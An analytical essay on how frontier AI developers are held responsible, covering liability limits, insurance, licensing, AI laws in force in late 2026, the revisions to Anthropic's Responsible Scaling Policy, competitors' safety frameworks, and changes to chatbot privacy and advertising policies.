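The gap affects what the developer will spend on safety. Suppose a six-month delay would halve the risk. The delay would be worth $50 billion to the public but at most $875 million to the company in avoided liability. If it costs $5 billion, a company motivated only by liability will not delay, though the public would gain ten times the cost. If the same 0.1% chance threatened only $1 trillion in damage, the company could pay for all of it, and halving the risk would be worth $500 million to both the company and the public.

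Liability has other weaknesses. Victims have to show which model contributed to an attack, and the attacker may have used several. Shareholders can sell their shares before the harm appears, and a severe enough disaster could leave no courts to hear the case.

### Insurance, licences and audits

Strict liability would let victims recover damages without proving that the developer was careless. American courts already apply it to blasting with explosives. It would help people who cannot show what a careful developer would have done, but it would not increase the assets the company has to pay them.

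Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money to what the developer could pay. The insurer would also inspect developers and charge the reckless ones more, as fire insurers do with warehouses. But if the law required cover of $50 billion, the money available after the $100 trillion disaster would rise only from 1.75% of the damage to 1.8%. Insurers could not offer much more, since the broker Aon put the total capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $700 billion at the end of 2024. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957 and makes them share the cost of a large accident, but the arrangement covers about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about damage above that.

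Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts could close the gap by awarding punitive damages for near misses. In the example, the company escapes liability for $98.25 billion of expected harm. If there is an even chance that the same recklessness first causes a smaller accident, punitive damages of $196.5 billion for that accident would make up the difference, and the company could pay them.

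The idea would make companies study their small failures closely, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation for actual harm. At nine times, the smaller accident would itself have to do about $22 billion of damage, and some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first.

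Under licensing, the government can refuse permission before the harm occurs, so the protection doesn't depend on anybody's ability to pay. The government can weigh the full $100 billion when it decides. To do this well, it needs tests that reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones, and each wrong refusal delays whatever good the model would have done. A licence also costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one.

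Audits are cheaper and less intrusive than licensing. They can show whether a developer did what it said, if the auditor is willing to criticise the company that pays it. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing it and $27 million for other work there. Even an honest report that a model is unsafe changes little unless someone can act on it. Audits therefore work best alongside a licence or a credible threat of penalties.

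### What binds developers in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest rules in force. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a set amount of training computation, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The delays to December 2027 and August 2028 that National Law Review reported in July apply to the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses.

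California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. But developers write their own frameworks, and the law does not let the state block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

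New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although WXXI News reported in October that developers must register from November 2026. Illinois also has its own law, SB 315.

The main federal measure is the accord that Donald Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Nearly two months later, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* still described a "federal regulatory vacuum".

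Securities law does oblige a listed company to warn its investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that there was "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate. Such a warning protects people who might otherwise buy shares without knowing the danger, but it does nothing for members of the public who already know the danger and cannot avoid it.

Ordinary liability law still applies. From 9 December 2026, new European rules make producers strictly liable when defective software, including AI, injures people or damages their property. The rules make it easier for victims to recover compensation, but do not help them when the company cannot pay.

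None of these American measures requires a developer to get permission before releasing a dangerous model. So even if responsibility must come from law, the law doesn't yet supply much of it in the United States, where most of the leading developers work.

### Slow laws, missing knowledge and foreign rivals

Law is slow. A California senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the governor vetoed it, and the milder SB 53 took effect almost two years after the first bill. Executives who act on their own can move faster, but Friedman rejected urgency as a reason for them to do so. He wrote that people who say a problem is too urgent for politics have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way by undemocratic means.

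His reply is strong against an executive who spends company money on a favourite cause, but much weaker against one who holds back a dangerous model. If the company waits, voters can still decide to allow the release, while a catastrophic release could permanently deprive them of that choice. An unelected executive therefore has more authority to withhold such a model than to release it. But waiting also harms people, such as patients who needed a cure sooner, so a company shouldn't treat its own delay as a permanent substitute for a public decision.

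Regulators' lack of knowledge is a harder problem to solve. Stavros Gadinis, who directs Berkeley's centre for law and business, told NPR that the companies know their models better than anyone, "to the extent that someone understands them". But regulators in other fields also depend on the firms they oversee for information. A drug company tests its own medicine and must give the results to the government, which can refuse approval if they are unconvincing. The company's greater knowledge is a reason to make it prove its case. AI regulators would still need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and developers can pay such people far more.

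*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with regulation. Liability works better when firms know more about the risk than the government does, because it leaves the decision to them and makes them pay for mistakes. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, so a sensible system would probably use liability for accidents a company can afford and require prior approval where an accident could cost more than the company can pay.

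A government can impose conditions on any foreign company that sells in its market, as the EU already does. This partly answers the remaining objection, that a strict country may let a lax one take the lead. National law is far less effective against a model that anyone can download from abroad, and no domestic licence covers what a Chinese developer releases in China.

But a law can reduce the danger without covering everyone. In the earlier example of five rivals, each 90% likely to be careful, there is a 59% chance that all of them are. A law that made four of them careful for certain would raise that to 90%. The improvement disappears if the fifth uses its freedom to pull ahead and its chance of being careful falls below 59%. Whether that happens depends on how far behind the fifth starts and how much the rules slow the others. A rule that delays a release by a month is much easier to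 defend on this ground than one that delays it by two years.

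## What became of the safety promises

American law mostly lets frontier developers write their own safety rules, so much depends on whether they keep those rules when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) provides the best evidence because it is the oldest of the safety frameworks and Anthropic has rewritten it often enough to show which promises last.

### The pledge to pause

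Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy consisted mostly of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day, and ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If the company couldn't get the next level's safeguards ready in time, it would pause training or delay the release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes Anthropic's later description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

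The pledge always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Several companies had similarly advanced models, so this could easily happen. If it did, Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was unconditional.

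Anthropic let an easier promise lapse first. In 2023 it said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3 protection, without having fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, though these lacked the detailed warning tests in the original promise. Competition is a poor explanation for this lapse, because Anthropic would not have lost customers by writing down a definition. Anthropic said it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

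Anthropic kept the larger promise, at least with Opus 4. It wasn't certain that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them anyway, including AI classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. However, eight days before the release, it had narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

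On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. It also began specifying safeguards only for the next level, rather than two levels ahead. Two other measures that Anthropic had said it would take on its own became recommendations to the whole industry. One was security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The other was a full written argument that automated AI research would not lead to catastrophe.

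Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It still promises ASL-3 protection for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its rivals do. It still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff who suspect violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs about the same.

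The main additions are a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover the company's models, including some unreleased ones that it uses internally. They explain what the models can do, what protections exist, how much danger remains and why the company went ahead. Williams and Freund say that no other frontier developer explains such decisions in a structured way.

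Anthropic must have outsiders review a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has cut a good deal from the public version. In April it also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's board, request reviews, and gave the trustees a say in who does them. The trustees and the board must also approve any report that justifies a decision partly on the ground that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

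Anthropic could still pause. TIME reported that it would delay development if its leaders believed that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition isn't met when the leading developers are level, which is when the model in *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the most danger. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even its unconditional promises. In November Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, but its founders started the company on that belief and would have to abandon it first.

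### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) admits that this mostly did not happen. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and developers release more powerful models before such studies finish.

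Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had expected, and the company concluded that it would eventually need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. A report by the research organisation RAND says that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

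Competition made the other problems urgent. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argues that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its founders used the same argument to justify entering the race, and the company now uses it to justify staying in. The argument has no clear limit, because almost any burdensome safeguard might let a less careful firm get ahead. In practice Anthropic seems to keep the safeguards that are not too burdensome, and it says that ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost.

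Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Daniela Amodei, defended it in a blog post. He accepts that the biggest change is dropping the implied promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he argues that the old policy gave the people assessing a model a strong reason to avoid finding that it had crossed a threshold, because that finding would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a halt. He also says that such policies were always supposed to work by leading to regulation, and that anyone inventing a new kind of risk management should expect to change it drastically.

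His point about incentives is good, but it supports a different remedy at least as well, which is to let an independent body decide whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic kept that decision and made the consequences of crossing the line less severe. Critics quoted in the second part of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* conclude more harshly that a company that can't trust itself to measure its own models has shown that self-governance doesn't work.

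### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In the first part of his review, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic broke its promise and that people had relied on it. Some outsiders recall employees repeatedly telling them that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bound the company, and say that people made career decisions based on that. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples. Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the exception for rivals was in the text and that the company had always said it would revise the policy.

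In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that promises bind us because we have deliberately given other people an assurance. He holds that we also have duties when we lead people to expect something without quite promising it, including a duty to warn them in time if we are going to disappoint them. Anthropic met this weaker duty by announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and Mowshowitz thanks it for doing so. Whether it also owed people the pause depends on what it had assured them. Anthropic gained trust, and probably staff, from people who believed the pledge was firm, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct them. If so, it can't fairly fall back on the footnote, which would have settled the matter if everyone had read it.

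Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and that keeping the pledge while using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how much danger its own models added. They prefer that the company state honestly what it will do and give more information. But they also see a loss to the public, because a pause would have been dramatic evidence that a leading developer was frightened of its own technology, and might have moved governments to act. A Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would probably not have the same effect.

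They suggest some easy promises that Anthropic could still have made, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither requires a rival's cooperation, so it is hard to see how competition could have stopped Anthropic from making either.

### The new documents in practice

Information only makes up for a lost pledge if it is reliable. Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it relied heavily on a small survey of the model's users. The survey had coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An ordinary reader of the report could not have discovered these weaknesses. METR agreed that the risk was very low,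 but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

In the 186-page second report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The classifiers are the main part of the ASL-3 protection against misuse that Anthropic had promised to keep whatever its rivals did. So a commitment that had survived the rewrite was not fully met for most of a year. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it, which is a point in favour of the reports.

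In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are still not among the core threats. The omission is odder because Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models, which can find software flaws. Some of the company's more costly precautions therefore come from outside its safety framework.

The Roadmap has mixed results. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company could have missed that goal, but another, to "launch" ambitious security research projects, only required it to start them. Anthropic replaced the second goal with more detailed ones in April.

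### What spread to other companies

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first RSP, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic takes credit for this, with some justification, but governments supplied a good part of the pressure. Britain asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had a framework, by Williams and Freund's count. The spread of these frameworks is the best evidence there is for the race to the top.

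Permission to relax safeguards spread as well. The table gives the main clauses on competitors in the order in which companies published them.

| Date | Company | How competitors could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It could relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It could lower them if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection |
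| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | It would rate a model as dangerous only if the model made possible a threat that existing tools did not |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It could adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It would adopt stronger ones if others did or if it had a clear lead |

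OpenAI's clause required it to first confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its protections at a more cautious level. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic's version 3.0 made much the same distinction a year later.

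Meta's test has a similar effect, though it looks different. In its framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk and to keep a "high" risk model in-house. But if a rival has already released something that gives attackers the same help, Meta's model adds less risk and can get a lower rating.

The companies may not have copied these clauses from one another. METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, had suggested wording for this sort of exception early on, and firms in the same position would probably have thought of it anyway. By the spring of 2025, three leading developers had each reserved the right to do less on safety if another developer did less, so one reckless company could give all three an excuse to do so.

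Companies were also late with the reports that show whether they follow their frameworks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document three weeks later. The company had called the release experimental, but millions of people could use it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final framework and published one in August. Between those dates, it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Their criticism was a small instance of the pressure that the race to the top is supposed to create, and xAI published a report the month after the release.

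### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues examined an older set of promises. Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. The researchers turned them into a detailed scoring guide and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

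OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their models, since a company with excellent but undisclosed security would also score zero, and there are good reasons not to publish every security detail. The study shows that the public usually can't tell whether companies kept their promises, which is a problem when the public has little else to rely on.

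Later that year, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a good deal by copying one another, as they are expected to do in a race to the top, but they had not yet done so.

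The first study measures disclosure, and the second measures the quality of written policies. Neither follows the companies over time, so neither can show that competition made them worse.

### How much of this was competition?

If Anthropic had no rivals, its tests would still be ambiguous and nobody would yet know how to build the strongest security, but it could wait for both to improve. The lack of regulation would matter less, because there would be no other developers to restrain. Of the causes Anthropic gives, ambiguous tests and safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build can therefore explain why it stopped writing rules for distant safety levels, but not why it gave up the promise to wait.

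It seems Anthropic would not have dropped the pledge without rivals, or at least without a strong need for revenue. A monopolist with Anthropic's computing bills might have dropped it too, because it would also lose money while it waited. We can't cleanly separate the effects of competition and the need for revenue using the public record, and the two are linked, since Anthropic needs so much money largely because it has to keep up with its rivals.

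The company's rising value is much weaker evidence, because a company growing this fast will be worth more than before on almost any date when it changes a policy. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge. But it also raised money at $61.5 billion in March 2025, the month it specified more of the capabilities that would require extra security, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

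Competition may do more harm under Anthropic's new rule than under its old one. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If two equally matched companies both follow the old rule and neither has yet cut its safeguards, each sees the other being careful and stays careful. If both follow the new rule, each may wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first, even though both would prefer the safer outcome. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards helps only once another company has adopted them, and only if they are cheap enough.

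### The threshold for accelerated research

A difficult case soon arose under Version 3.0, which covers the danger that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the process. By late 2026 there were two ways to reach the threshold for this danger, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company says its newest released model isn't close to that. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. AI's own work must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic only has to expect such a doubling for the threshold to be reached.

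In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that the leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

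METR's separate finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled rested partly on test scores, which had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. The plausible range, 1.5 to 2.8, included values both below and above the threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' findings alongside the RSP, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check her reading. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

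Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised a report within weeks on the company's standing against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic gave an answer sooner, in the paperwork for its share sale. On 26 October it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had missed one in the past and might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before the listing, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

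The day before, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is a forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have prompted the declaration sooner than the voluntary RSP would have, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, but nobody can sue over the RSP in the same way.

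This case gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Under the 2025 version of the RSP, a finding of roughly this kind would have required Anthropic to have protection against theft by hostile states before going further, unless the exception for rivals applied. The current version requires much less. Anthropic has to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, such as keeping central records of critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The company was willing to declare the threshold met based on a forecast, but it might have resisted if the declaration had meant a halt.

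Anthropic then went beyond those goals. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had also built highly restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable. Amodei wants every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. As in version 3.0, the company does less alone than it thinks the industry should do together.

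Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts. It also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. Amodei says he will extend the delay beyond January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security. The old pledge would also have made Anthropic wait until the safeguards were ready, but the company would have had to define "ready" beforehand.

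## What became of the privacy and advertising promises

Privacy promises should be easier to keep than safety promises, because a leaked or misused conversation directly harms the customer, who can switch to another developer. If buyers reward care that protects them, as Anthropic's founders argue, they should reward privacy. Large companies have rewarded it and received good terms. Terms for people who use chatbots at home have mostly worsened since 2025. Many of these users pay nothing, and developers have found two ways to earn money from what they type.

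### Two uses for a conversation

A developer can train its next model on a conversation, or it can use the conversation to choose an advertisement.

Chats are good training data because they show people bringing real problems, rejecting bad answers and explaining what they wanted instead, which the web mostly lacks. In the Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that developers say they have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, so their own customers are an obvious source of more. Because quantity matters most, a developer gains by making training on chats the default and by storing them long enough to use for several models. It doesn't need to know who the customers are, so it could remove their names without losing much. But it can't easily remove a conversation from a trained model, and models sometimes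 repeat personal details from their training data.

Advertising depends on knowing about the individual user. Somebody who asks how to repair an old boiler may be about to buy a new one, and a boiler company would pay to reach her. The developer can choose a better ad if it remembers that she has just bought a house, so it has a reason to keep a record of each user. It also has a reason to keep her chatting, since a longer conversation has room for more ads. Detaching chats from accounts protects people whose chats go into training, but it would make personalised advertising impossible.

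Training on users' chats and showing them ads are separate choices. Anthropic trains on consumers' chats but shows no ads, while OpenAI does both with its free users.

### Anthropic changes its default

Until September 2025, Anthropic's policy was to train on a consumer's chats only if she had "explicitly opted in". The company announced the end of that policy on 28 August in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions on those accounts. If a user allowed training, Anthropic would keep her chats for five years, rather than the 30 days that still applied to everyone else. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

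Anthropic said it was "giving users the choice", although they already had one. The change affected people who weren't paying attention. TechYes says existing users saw a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button and, in smaller print below the main text, a switch for training that Anthropic had already set to "On". Anyone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work, without changing the switch, agreed to the training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms of service.

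Such details can decide the result. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to become donors. When the default was to donate, 82% kept it, and when there was no default, 79% agreed to donate. Anthropic could have used the third method and asked its users to choose with no answer preselected. OpenAI's switch was also on by default, and King and colleagues think its label, "Improve the model for everyone", makes people feel guilty about turning it off.

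In 2019, the European Union's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, in a case about a lottery run by a company called Planet49. But European law also lets companies process some data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the intrusion. According to Wheeler, Anthropic claimed such an interest in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society, which made the company's public purpose part of its legal case for using people's data.

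Anthropic handled parts of the change well. It told users by email as well as in the pop-up, left out old chats unless a user resumed them, and promised not to train on chats that users deleted. It also argued that real conversations would improve safety by helping it detect scams and abuse, which is plausible because real attempts at misuse are hard to invent. The same argument would have applied with the switch set to "Off" by default, though Anthropic would presumably have collected far fewer chats.

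A user might have chosen Claude in 2024 because Anthropic didn't train on chats without permission. When the policy changed, the company gave her a notice and a working switch to turn training off, which is probably all that American law required. But under the old policy, she hadn't needed to look out for such notices. Now a hasty click could let Anthropic train on her chats, and if she resumed an old conversation about her divorce while the switch was on, that conversation could be used too. If she noticed a month later and turned the switch off, Anthropic would stop using her chats in future training, but ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* notes that she could not withdraw data it had already used.

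Privacy promises have more legal force than safety frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy, and in 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook. But a company can usually change its policy for the future if it gives proper notice, so it is fairly free to decide how long a promise lasts.

### Six developers' policies

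Anthropic's rivals were already training on consumers' chats when it changed its default. The Stanford researchers read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and added Anthropic's later change. They sorted the contents by hand into categories taken mainly from California's privacy law. OpenAI had spread its rules across six documents, which makes it unlikely that many users read them all.

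All six companies appeared to train on chats by default. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window, because the written policies didn't mention such training. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose 3 or 36. If its human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, detached from the user's account.

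The companies also had different policies on children. Anthropic required users to be at least 18 but did not check their ages. Microsoft let teenagers use its chatbot but did not train on their chats, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI let teenagers have accounts and did not say that they treated teenagers' data differently, so the researchers inferred that both companies probably trained on it.

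The study covers what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and vague wording left the researchers unsure what some of the policies meant. They list Google in a table as offering a way to opt out of training, but say in the text that it had no clear route. Both descriptions are fair, because a Gemini user could stop most training by turning off a setting called Gemini Apps Activity, but few people would guess the setting's purpose from its name.

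Meta went further after the study. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use chats about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose ads. The only way to opt out was to stop using the assistant. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, where privacy law is stricter. Meta was not being hypocritical, since it had not promised anything better, but its users got less protection than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

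### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" as a business model for OpenAI, but in January 2026 the company announced that ads were coming. Tubefilter (2026) noted that OpenAI had not directly addressed the discrepancy. Altman had never promised to keep ads out, and by mid-2025 he had softened, saying he wasn't totally against them. According to Storyboard18, he attributed the decision to the cost of infrastructure and the number of people who would rather not pay. But OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes its subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong", so ads do not appear to have been a last resort.

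OpenAI set out five principles with the announcement. Ads would support its mission and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalisation, and the company would put their trust ahead of revenue. On 9 February, OpenAI began showing ads to US adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

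In January OpenAI planned to choose ads "based on your current conversation". When the test started three weeks later, OpenAI was also using past chats and past responses to ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). This didn't break the January principles, which had mentioned personalisation. The principles mainly limit what advertisers receive, and they leave OpenAI free to learn as much as it likes from a conversation, provided that it matches the ads itself. Advertisers can still learn about users from their clicks. If a lender's ad appears only beside conversations about debt, anyone who clicks on it has probably been discussing debt.

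European users have more say. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, found three options in the privacy policy that OpenAI published for the European Union in August:

- **Personalised ads** draw on account details, earlier chats and other data, and OpenAI needs the user's consent.
- **Generic ads** draw on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, and OpenAI relies on its legitimate interest.
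- **No ads** is also possible on a free account, with extra limits on use.

*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the ads did not draw on past chats or memories, but this is true only of generic ads. In the United States, OpenAI personalises ads unless the user switches this off. The company and product are the same in both places, so the law probably explains most of the difference.

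The ad business has grown fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. In October the company said that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which it was extending to 89 countries. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites Fortune's estimate that OpenAI will book about $2.5 billion in ad revenue for the year.

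Yet $1 billion a year is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. Meta took in about $50 for each daily user of its apps in 2024. If OpenAI wants to close even part of that gap, it will be under pressure to use more of what it knows about people. In October it added partners that measure whether an ad led to a purchase. Advertisers can also now send their sales data into the system, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. OpenAI can therefore learn what some people bought as well as what they asked ChatGPT.

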